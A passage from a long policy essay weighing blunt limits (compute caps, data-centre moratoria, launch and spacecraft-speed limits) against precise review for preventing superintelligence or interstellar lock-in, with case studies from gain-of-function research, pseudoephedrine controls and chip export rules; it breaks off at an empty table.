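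From 2030, Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom. Companies would instead have to publish their algorithms so that others with enough compute could build comparable models, but a university without that much compute would gain little from the published algorithms.

### Why rival governments might settle for a number

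Suppose the United States and China each promised that their AI judges would refuse to help build superintelligence. Each would have to check that the other's judges refused the right requests, including those from the other's own military. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior from its parameters, and a developer can change a judge overnight. If a rival's judge began to refuse less, as GPT-5.5 did in mid-2026, a government could not tell whether the change was an accident or a breach of the agreement.

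Chips are easier to check, because an inspector can count them, seal them and come back later. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument about what the parties agreed to. Scher and colleagues cite two earlier treaties. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the naval treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, though neither limit marked the exact point where a weapon became dangerous.

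Sometimes a treaty leaves out a dangerous activity because nobody can check it. The test ban of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political difficulties for detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Governments that insist on verification will tend to limit large, fixed installations, even if some of the danger lies elsewhere.

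This is the best argument for a blunt limit, because a more precise one is useless if the parties do not trust it enough to sign. But it supports limits on the number of chips more than limits on how they are used. The same chip can train a new model or answer a student's question, so inspectors need some way to tell these uses apart to enforce a FLOP limit.

One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training usually moves much more data between chips than ordinary use does. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work by Google DeepMind that made training across distant sites about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Further such progress would weaken both the slow-cable method and the assumption that governments need only watch large data centres. The MIRI draft would restrict this research for that reason.

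The middle band of the MIRI draft also allows arguments about a training run's purpose, which a numerical limit was supposed to prevent. An American inspector who suspects that a Chinese run has a military purpose can refuse to approve it, and the Chinese inspector can retaliate. The agreement avoids such arguments only for runs that are clearly above or below the band.

### Dangerous work below the limit

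*The LLM Mirage*, a paper on AI and national security, argues that training compute is a poor measure of danger because a small model trained on specialized data may be more useful to a weapons programme than a large general-purpose one. This is a very strong objection to a FLOP limit meant to prevent every kind of misuse, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, because a superintelligence built with current methods would probably need a lot of compute.

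A cap on training leaves some routes open, even to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up its creation much through use alone. That assumption is weaker now because coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, as Alexander notes. Scher and colleagues accept that if models can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control their use as well as their training. Restricting everyday use would affect far more legitimate work than capping training.

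Better algorithms are another route. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, examines 36 improvements in the training of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates the total operations used to develop each one and the capacity of the hardware, then asks which improvements would have stayed within various caps.

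About half of the algorithmic improvements counted would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019), or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft lets people use 16 H100s without monitoring, so it also restricts research. The estimate counts improvements without weighing them by their contribution. If the half that needed more compute contributed most of the progress, a cap would slow progress more than the count suggests. The compute needed for the more demanding improvements was also doubling each year, so a fixed cap might restrict more of them over time.

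### How a falling threshold reaches ordinary work

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A limit that stayed at 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow more capable models every year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to divide their limits by three each year. If progress continued at that rate, the thresholds would fall as follows:

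| Years after the start | Training ban (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Equipment newly above the cluster limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | Supercomputers |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | A standard server with eight H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | A workstation with two H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.59 | A single H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.20 | A PC with a third of an H100's capacity |
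| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 | A PC with a tenth of an H100's capacity |

After a little over four years, the training ban would cover runs of 10^22 FLOP, which originally needed no approval. By the fifth year, the cluster limit would cover most of the consumer PCs in MIRI's comparison. It would then be much harder to enforce, because nobody can find every PC by satellite. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

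Algorithmic progress therefore affects a compute cap much as disguise affects an AI judge. But better evidence can make the judge more accurate, and it can't do the same for a cap that only counts computation.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a similar invention, about two H100s could do work that had needed 16, perhaps with little warning. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That makes one less likely within ten years, but over several centuries one would still be likely.

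Cheaper hardware creates a similar problem even if the threshold never moves. Alexander estimates that the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $14,000 after ten years, and many small businesses would own one. The limit would then restrict people its designers had meant to leave alone.

The MIRI draft tries to stop the drift by restricting research on algorithms and chips. Plan A allows the research but makes companies publish it, so that regulators can spot a dangerous method early and agree to ban it. It also steers companies towards progress that comes from larger data centres, because governments cannot recall an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. But publication also gives secret projects access to the research.

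Neither response is likely to last for a whole long reflection. Alexander expects a deal like Plan A to become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on university-owned hardware, and wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The MIRI draft might last longer if its research restrictions worked. If they slowed algorithmic progress to a hundredth of its recent rate, the compute needed would fall by two-thirds every century. On MIRI's comparison between H100s and consumer hardware, the cluster limit would still fall to the level of a single PC within about 350 to 460 years.

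## Limits on energy and rocket launch

Governments could also limit the electricity that computers run on, or the rockets that carry machines into space. Like a cap on FLOP, each limit separates projects by a single quantity, so it is precise only if dangerous projects need far more of that quantity than legitimate ones do.

Suppose every legitimate project needs at most 10 units of an input and every dangerous one needs at least 100. A cap anywhere between 10 and 100 then stops every dangerous project and no legitimate ones. But if some dangerous projects need only 5 units, a cap low enough to stop every dangerous project also stops every legitimate project that needs more than 5.

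An engineered virus needs little electricity and no rocket, so neither limit would stop it. Training a superintelligence would probably take a great deal of electricity, but so do many ordinary computing jobs. A fast interstellar probe is the most promising case for these limits, because it needs far more energy per kilogram than any spacecraft so far.

### Pausing new data centres

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, counts a site as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts any site that has a capacity of more than 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or equipment racks that can each draw at least 20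 kilowatts.

Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centres, and had expressly ended the moratorium. One of these laws would have to require the federal government to review AI products before release. The bill would therefore impose a blunt limit on building and upgrading these sites until officials could judge each product.

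The bill in the second case does not mention AI. Frontier, a US government supercomputer that scientists use for climate and materials research, is liquid-cooled and draws more than 20 megawatts. The bill does not exempt research, so it would apparently block an upgrade to Frontier as well as a new site for training chatbots.

Existing data centres could keep running under the moratorium. A 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of servers and cooling. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these chips would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in less than a day. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still train dangerous models with the large stock they already have.

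New York has gone further than Congress. The law firm Davis Polk's client note *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes a bill and an executive order. On 4 June the legislature passed the bill, a one-year pause on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* adds that the bill exempts projects already under construction. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill at that point. On 14 July she signed the executive order, which suspends most pending state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish an environmental study.

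The order is also narrower than the bill because it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, so a university could still build a large computer for biomedical work. These exemptions make the order more precise, but somebody has to decide what a site is mainly for, and developers have a reason to describe it favourably. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider whether they can restructure a project below 50 megawatts or whether an exemption applies. This advice is legal, and it covers both ways around such a limit: using less of the input and describing the work differently.

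### What a megawatt figure leaves out

An electricity meter does not show whether a data centre is training a new model, screening drugs or streaming films, and the amounts of electricity these uses need overlap heavily. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. For average American households that is about 120 megawatts, well above both of New York's thresholds. A limit that applies to a site for training superintelligence will therefore also apply to most sites that answer students' questions. Newer chips also do more operations per watt, so a site that stays below the threshold becomes more capable each time its owner replaces the chips.

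Preventing catastrophe is only one of the federal bill's aims. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) also lists protecting workers, privacy and the environment, and keeping electricity prices from rising. New York's order is mainly about local effects. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", or with noise or damage to the water supply.

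For these local aims, a megawatt threshold is fairly precise. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts puts much the same strain on the grid whatever it computes, so measuring its power draw comes close to measuring the harm. But a threshold that protects electricity customers well can still be a poor way to prevent superintelligence. If New York's order drives a developer to Ohio, the move relieves New York's grid but doesn't change the danger from the developer's AI.

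Supporters of the federal bill want time for democratic decisions. Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and that a few billionaires should not settle the matter alone. Critics worry about losing a race with China. According to Daly, Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag". The bill would partly address this objection by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. China could still use the chips it has and make its own, so the objection remains strong unless China agrees to a similar limit. Hughes and Chayes (2026) report a more local worry among employers in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*.

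A single false positive can defeat a blunt limit. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a ban on data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills considered a moratorium appropriate but vetoed this one because it would have stopped a popular project in the town of Jay. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted that project, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Legislators had debated an exemption, but the final bill lacked one, so Maine ended up with no limit.

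The federal bill has not passed either chamber. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records that the House version went to committee on 24 June and was still there in late August. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support for it in July. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that on 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass it. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

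### What launch reviewers already examine

Officials already review most projects individually before launch. Only about a dozen countries can launch satellites into orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the payload before a commercial launch, unless another agency is responsible for it. The applicant describes the payload's purpose, owner, hazardous materials, destination and planned operations. The FAA can refuse if the launch would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's treaty obligations.

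The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, and COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, publishes detailed planetary protection guidelines. The guidelines depend on the destination and the type of mission. A visit to an ordinary asteroid requires few precautions, while a Mars lander may typically carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. A mission to Jupiter's moon Europa must keep the chance of contaminating the ocean under its ice below one in 10,000. This is a threshold probability like the one in the blocking rule, and it lets most missions proceed with little delay.

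These reviews show that governments can examine a spacecraft's purpose and destination without stopping ordinary launches. To prevent lock-in, reviewers would also have to ask whether a craft can copy itself or build anything at its destination, because even a sterile probe could claim a star system.

They would also need to check the answers. In 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, which are microscopic animals. The Arch Mission Foundation had included them in its part of the cargo without telling the lander's operators. A self-copying machine of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg imagine might weigh 30 grams and could be just as easy to hide.

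A company can also look for a more permissive launch site. The US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorize four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018 and later paid a $900,000 penalty. The penalty may have deterred other companies, but it came after the satellites were in orbit, which would be too late to stop an interstellar probe.

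### Banning launches or departures

A ban on all launches would be far less precise than a review. The more than 250 orbital launches in 2024 carried payloads that included weather satellites, navigation satellites and scientific instruments. None carried a self-copying interstellar probe, so a ban that year would have produced only false positives. A ban would also have kept telescopes such as Hubble from reaching space. It would prevent anyone from replacing the satellites that help inspectors find hidden data centres, which would eventually weaken a cap on computing power.

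A rule on craft leaving the solar system would affect very few missions. Only five working spacecraft have been sent on paths out of it: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. But a complete ban on departures would have blocked these missions, which gave humanity its first close views of the outer planets and Pluto. An exemption for craft that cannot copy themselves would have allowed all five.

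The rule would have to cover changes of course after launch. Voyager 2 flew past four planets before it left the solar system, and a craft declared as a mission to Neptune could also continue outward. An operator can alter the planned path after reviewers have calculated it. Checking what the craft can build is therefore safer than relying on a promise about where it will stop, unless an AI overseer travels aboard.

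Rules on launches from Earth would also not cover anything people build in space. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with machines that take Mercury apart over about three decades and turn it into solar collectors around the sun. The collectors then power the launch of the probes. Once the first machines had left Earth, the project would need no more rockets from there.

### The energy of a fast probe

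The kinetic energy of a craft with mass *m* moving at speed *v* is:

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, γ is about 1.005, so each kilogram has about 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy, or 125 gigawatt-hours. A kilogram in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second and has about 30 million joules. The fast probe has about 15 million times as much energy per kilogram.

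| Project | Energy of motion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg in low orbit | 8.4 kilowatt-hours | Less than a third of a US household's daily electricity |
| 1 kg launched from Earth directly out of the solar system | 38 kilowatt-hours | 4.5 times the energy in low orbit |
| 1 kg at a tenth of light speed | 125 gigawatt-hours | A 20-megawatt data centre running for about eight and a half months |
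| 500 tons at a tenth of light speed | 62,500 terawatt-hours | About two years of the world's electricity |

Fast probes need so much more energy per kilogram than ordinary spacecraft that a limit on energy per kilogram could separate the two almost perfectly. A limit on total energy would not work, because a medium-sized data centre uses more in a year than a one-kilogram probe would need. The probe would not stand out in a country's electricity statistics, and a cap strict enough to stop it would also close the data centre.

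Governments could apply the limit as a maximum speed. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 192 kilometres per second as it fell towards the sun. A maximum of 1,000 kilometres per second would have allowed every past mission, and a probe at a tenth of light speed would exceed it thirtyfold. Inspectors would enforce the maximum by looking for equipment that can push a craft that fast. Chemical rockets cannot, because the fuel they would need is impossibly heavy.

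One alternative is to push a reflective sail with a laser. Breakthrough Starshot, a research project announced in 2016, proposed using a 100-gigawatt laser array for a few minutes to accelerate craft weighing a few grams to a fifth of light speed. The array would be conspicuous because its output would be about a fifth of the average US electricity supply, but its grid connection might not stand out. Ten minutes at full power takes about 17 gigawatt-hours, which a project could store over five weeks using a 20-megawatt connection. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the lasers as well as the power lines.

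Monitoring would also have to cover power generated in space, which no utility on Earth would record. A laser that pushes a sail to a tenth of light speed transfers only about a tenth of the light's energy to the craft, so a one-kilogram probe needs roughly 1,250 gigawatt-hours of light. A square of orbiting solar panels about 600 metres on a side, converting 30 percent of the sunlight, could generate that much energy in a year. Losses in the laser would make the required area larger.

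Large power supplies in space may also become normal. Google and SpaceX have announced plans for data centres in orbit, and a one-gigawatt station would use 125 gigawatt-hours in just over five days. A cap on all power in space would then be about as imprecise as one on Earth. A rule against aiming powerful beams at small craft would remain precise, but inspectors would need access to the stations to enforce it.

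Nuclear fuel is another way around a limit on electricity. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 22 gigawatt-hours, so in principle about six kilograms contain the energy a one-kilogram probe needs. A real rocket would need far more because it also has to accelerate its fuel and engine. Controls on nuclear material and a payload review could catch such a craft before launch.

Armstrong and Sandberg's full plan would be very hard to hide, because it would use six hours of the sun's output, about as much energy as humanity would use in 14 billion years at its present rate. But a single probe to a nearby star could start a much smaller expansion. A 30-gram machine at half the speed of light has only about 116 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, though the fuel to slow it down at its destination would add a great deal to the energy needed for launch. If the probe arrived safely, it could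 build copies using the new star's energy, where no limit set on Earth would apply.

An energy limit would not stop slow probes unless it also stopped ordinary missions to the outer planets. Leaving the solar system takes only 4.5 times as much energy per kilogram as reaching low orbit, and less with help from Jupiter's gravity. At Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres per second, a craft would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, which may be longer than the whole reflection.

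A probe that stayed just below the maximum of 1,000 kilometres per second would arrive in about 1,300 years. If an authority noticed the probe, it could launch a craft at a tenth of light speed up to 1,200 years after the probe left and still arrive first, but it would have to exempt that craft from its own speed limit. It might also never notice a small, dark object between the stars. A reflection that lasted tens of thousands of years would therefore need payload review as well as an energy limit, because only inspecting the craft could show whether a slow probe could copy itself.

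## What broad restrictions cost science and growth

A maximum speed for spacecraft would have done no harm to science so far. Most broad limits do more harm, and counting blocked projects misses part of it.

### Four ways to lose legitimate work

Suppose a cap on computing time affects four vaccine teams. One gives up. Another is delayed two years until it gets an exemption. A third never forms, because the scientist who would have led it expected a refusal and chose another subject. The fourth moves to a country without a cap.

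Officials can count the team that gave up and the team that waited, because both applied, but nobody has a record of the team that never formed. The move abroad may do very little harm to the world's science, but it weakens the cap, because a weapons team can move too. The harm from a delay depends on what the work was for. If the disease is still spreading after two years, the world loses two years of the vaccine's benefit, but it may lose all of the benefit if the vaccine was meant for an outbreak that has since ended.

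### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two draft papers described mutating H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Supporters of such experiments want to learn which mutations to watch for before they appear in nature.

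In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. Although none of these accidents involved an engineered virus, the White House responded on 17 October by pausing federal funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

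The pause withheld funding from every federal agency but did not reach privately funded work. The head of an agency could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", so useful work that could wait did not qualify. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had funded the ferret experiments, lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, after 38 months.

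The pause halted 21 projects, 10 of which later received individual exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought the other 11 were probably obsolete by the time the pause ended. Epstein records that two frozen projects passed a new review in 2018, after changes that raised their benefits and lowered their risks. If those two were among the 11, the pause delayed 12 projects and ended nine.

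Officials tested the 10 exempted projects for urgency, not safety, so these projects were not necessarily false positives. Officials could exempt a risky project that the country needed at once and leave a harmless one frozen because nobody needed it soon. Still, the exemptions show that officials regretted nearly half of the stops enough to reverse them.

One of the reversals concerned MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Ordinary mice do not catch it, so researchers had been passing the virus from animal to animal to make it infect mice readily, so that they could test drugs and vaccines on them. This made the virus more infectious in a mammal, so the pause applied. KCUR (2014) reported that within a week, scientists told a federal advisory committee that stopping such work during an outbreak was unwise. Officials quickly let the mouse project resume, according to BuzzFeed News'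 *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*.

The pause also stopped work that its terms allowed. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* exempted testing naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous, and HHS also said that flu surveillance should continue. But Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the advisory committee that her stop-work order covered surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Whoever writes such an order, like the designers of an AI judge, has more to fear from missing a dangerous project than from stalling a permitted one.

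How much the pause harmed vaccine research is harder to establish. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how data from such experiments can help. Twice a year, experts working with the World Health Organization compare new flu viruses with existing vaccine strains and decide where a new strain is needed. In 2013 Cambodia had 26 human cases of H5N1, more than double the total for the previous eight years. The viruses carried mutations that earlier experiments had linked to spread between mammals, so the experts prioritized a vaccine strain based on one of these viruses over strains for other groups of viruses.

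The rise in cases and other changes in the viruses had already led the experts to propose a new strain for that group. The gain-of-function data therefore influenced which virus they chose and how soon, but probably not whether they acted. The data also came from before the pause, so the example shows the kind of knowledge the pause put at risk, but not that the pause delayed a vaccine. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in 2017 that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. If he is right, losing the nine projects did little harm.

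A more selective rule would still have had to deal with overlapping methods. Loss-of-function research removes or weakens an organism's properties and can help scientists make safer vaccines. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that it uses the same experimental procedures as gain-of-function research and that the two often appear in the same study, so a rule aimed at one will affect the other.

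Some virologists objected that nobody can know what a modified virus will do before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on expectations, because a review after the experiment would be too late. The same difficulty leads Scher and colleagues to cap training before anyone knows what a model can do.

### Work that nobody proposed

The rule that replaced the pause in 2017 was much narrower. It applied to experiments likely to create a virus that would spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine production. HHS reviewed only four proposals under the rule in seven years. The department approved the two that the pause had frozen, funded only the less risky parts of the third, and rejected the fourth.

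Epstein contrasts this number with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research of the kind the rule covers. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If neither explains the gap, most of the research the rule was meant to catch was escaping review. A rule that leads to only four reviews in seven years puts little burden on science, but it may also provide little protection.

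Even a narrow rule can discourage scientists from proposing research. In a 2023 New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen American virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments across their profession. Some had stopped proposing such work because plans were stuck in long, opaque reviews. The virologists had an interest in lighter rules, and political pressure after COVID-19 also played a part, so the report does not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, it suggests that slow and unpredictable review can discourage research that reviewers would have approved.

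The same report quoted scientists who thought the restrictions were driving research to countries with weaker biosafety. Biosafety Now's *Chilly New York times*, a post by critics of gain-of-function research, disputes that science lost anything, arguing that the experiments are useless to health officials. But if the research did move, the critics have as much reason to worry as the virologists, because even useless experiments are more dangerous in a less careful laboratory.

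### What cold medicine buyers lost

Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine are closer to a limit on chips, because they act on a physical input. The drug's makers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, and few factories can carry out the complex process of producing either. Pseudoephedrine also effectively treats a blocked nose.

The controls worked best, though briefly, when the government disrupted the supply of these ingredients in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly recovered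 within 18 months.

Illegal drug makers repeatedly found sources of ingredients that the law did not yet cover. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder, so makers turned to tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993 and larger sales in 1996, but exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets that many cold pills are sold in. Makers then bought cold pills. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how many a person could buy, and most made buyers show identification. Shops had to keep the pills out of customers' reach and, in many states, record who bought them. Federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

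In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used the different starting dates to separate the effect of these laws from national trends. Police discovered about 36 percent fewer methamphetamine laboratories. Small laboratories accounted for much of the drop, so production capacity fell by only about a quarter. The price did not rise, and neither workplace nor hospital drug tests showed a fall in use. Dobkin and colleagues think that drugs from elsewhere, especially Mexico, replaced the local supply.

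When Mexico's own restrictions disrupted methamphetamine production there in 2007 and 2008, US production rose to compensate, according to the US Department of Justice. Some US states went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker conclude that these laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to have much effect on drug use, because production may shift out of state.

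The shop rules still did some good, since home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste. But the burden fell mainly on people with colds. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* (Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham, 2015) estimated how large a discount would make up for each restriction by having people choose between cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. On average, people wanted $9.68 off a box they had to request at the counter and $14.17 off one that required a prescription. These were hypothetical purchases by online workers, who may have paid less attention to price than they would in a shop.

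UPMC (2024), a medical centre in Pittsburgh, reports that American pharmacies bought 13.2 billion units of pseudoephedrine products between 2012 and 2021. If a box holds 20 units, that is 66 million boxes a year. At $9.68 a box, the inconvenience cost roughly $640 million a year nationwide. That is less than a hundredth of a percent of the US economy, but it is a large sum for a rule that did not measurably reduce drug use.

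The total leaves out everyone who switched to another medicine. A pharmacist recalls in Scientific American that manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine in the products they kept on open shelves, and that many customers did not notice. Pharmacies bought 19.8 billion units of phenylephrine products over the same ten years. Finlay and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that phenylephrine tablets relieve a blocked nose better than a placebo. Many people whom no official had refused anything therefore paid for medicine that probably did not work.

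The 1995 change in supply reduced drug use for a while, but the rules for shops did not. Dobkin and colleagues add that the shop rules, unlike earlier federal controls on the ingredients, burdened ordinary retailers and customers. A limit is likely to be more precise when it applies close to the factory, where few honest buyers need large amounts. Lowering a computing cap from data centres to home computers would be a step in the wrong direction, much like moving drug controls from bulk powder to the pharmacy counter.

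### Firms outside the target of chip controls

Companies may also restrict more than a rule requires. The United States limits exports of advanced chips and other strategic technologies to particular Chinese customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) followed the American suppliers of those customers. After the government restricted a customer, its suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers as well, including some the government had not targeted. The suppliers did not replace them with partners at home or in friendly countries. They lost a total of about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell.

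The $130 billion reflects the future profits investors expected the suppliers to lose, so it does not directly measure lost output. It also covers more than chips, and it does not measure what researchers in China or elsewhere could no longer do. It does show why the text of a rule is a poor guide to its collateral damage. A supplier that cannot tell which customer the government will restrict next may find it safer to leave the market, just as the officials who stopped flu surveillance may have found it safer to write a broad order.

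### From a slower rate to a lower level

The economic harm from a restriction depends on whether it lowers output by a fixed share or slows output growth. If inspections use up 1 percent of output, people are 1 percent poorer in the first year and still 1 percent poorer in the three-hundredth. When the inspections end, output recovers. The inconvenience to buyers of cold medicine is mostly a loss of this kind.

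A slower growth rate causes a loss that accumulates. If a restriction lowers growth by *d* per year for *T* years, output at the end is lower than it would have been by the share:

1 − *e*^(−*dT*)

For half a percentage point over 50 years, *dT* is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, and the loss is about 22 percent. A cap could have this effect if computer-based research supplied a quarter of an economy's 2 percent growth and the cap stopped all of it. The table shows how the loss grows with time:

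| Years of restriction | Output lost at the end | Time behind the unrestricted economy | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.5 years | 1.2 times |
| 50 | 22% | 12.5 years | 2.1 times |
| 300 | 78% | 75 years | 90 times |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 250 years | 3.3 million times |

If growth returns to 2 percent after 50 years, output stays 22 percent below the path it would have followed without the restriction. The loss is permanent in that sense, but the restricted economy still reaches every level of output that the unrestricted one would have reached, with a delay of 12.5 years. If the restriction never ends, the gap keeps widening.

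The loss could also be temporary. Researchers might return to postponed ideas as soon as they were allowed to, and growth might exceed 2 percent until output caught up. People would still have lost the extra income in the meantime. Catching up is less likely if specialists have retired or changed fields, or if projects have become obsolete, as Collins thought most of the frozen virus studies had.

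The last row is unrealistic because no economy can grow by a factor of millions on a fixed supply of energy and materials. If growth has a ceiling, both economies eventually reach it, and the restriction only delays the slower one. In the 300-year row, people in the restricted economy are 90 times as rich as we are, and they might not mind much that they could have been 400 times as rich.

Restricting AI could lower annual growth by more than half a percentage point. If AI would have raised growth from 2 to 5 percent, a cap that prevented this for ten years would leave output 26 percent lower, a larger loss than from growing half a point slower each year for 50 years. IFP, an American think tank, warned in 2026 that slowing the most advanced AI could mean giving up faster growth and new cures, and Scher and colleagues partly concede this.

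IFP proposes a narrower approach for AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Governments would identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing models. A ban on data centres would also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. Under IFP's plan, much of the computing power diverted from restricted research would still be used productively, so *d* would be smaller than the amount of restricted work suggests. The plan would be difficult to enforce because someone would have to verify how the chips are being used.

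### What a delay is worth

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling the stars later than it could. The energy from stars could support enormous numbers of people, and by his larger estimate about 10^38 potential lives are lost with each century of delay. Bostrom argued against haste, even though this loss seems to be a powerful argument for it. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would waste only a small part of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

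If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, 1 percent of its value equals ten million years. By the same reasoning, losing the 12.5 years in the growth example would be worth accepting for a reduction in risk of about one in 80 million.

People alive now can object that the delay would harm them and that they would never see its benefit. Around 60 million people die each year. If a restriction delays technology that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, six million more people die for each year of delay. But extinction would also kill everyone alive now, so their interests do not all favour speed. Bostrom accepted that speed matters as well as safety for someone who cares only about existing people, because those people benefit only if the technology arrives while they are alive.

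Changing one premise at a time shows how much depends on each. The question in every row is how long a delay is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

| Premises | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
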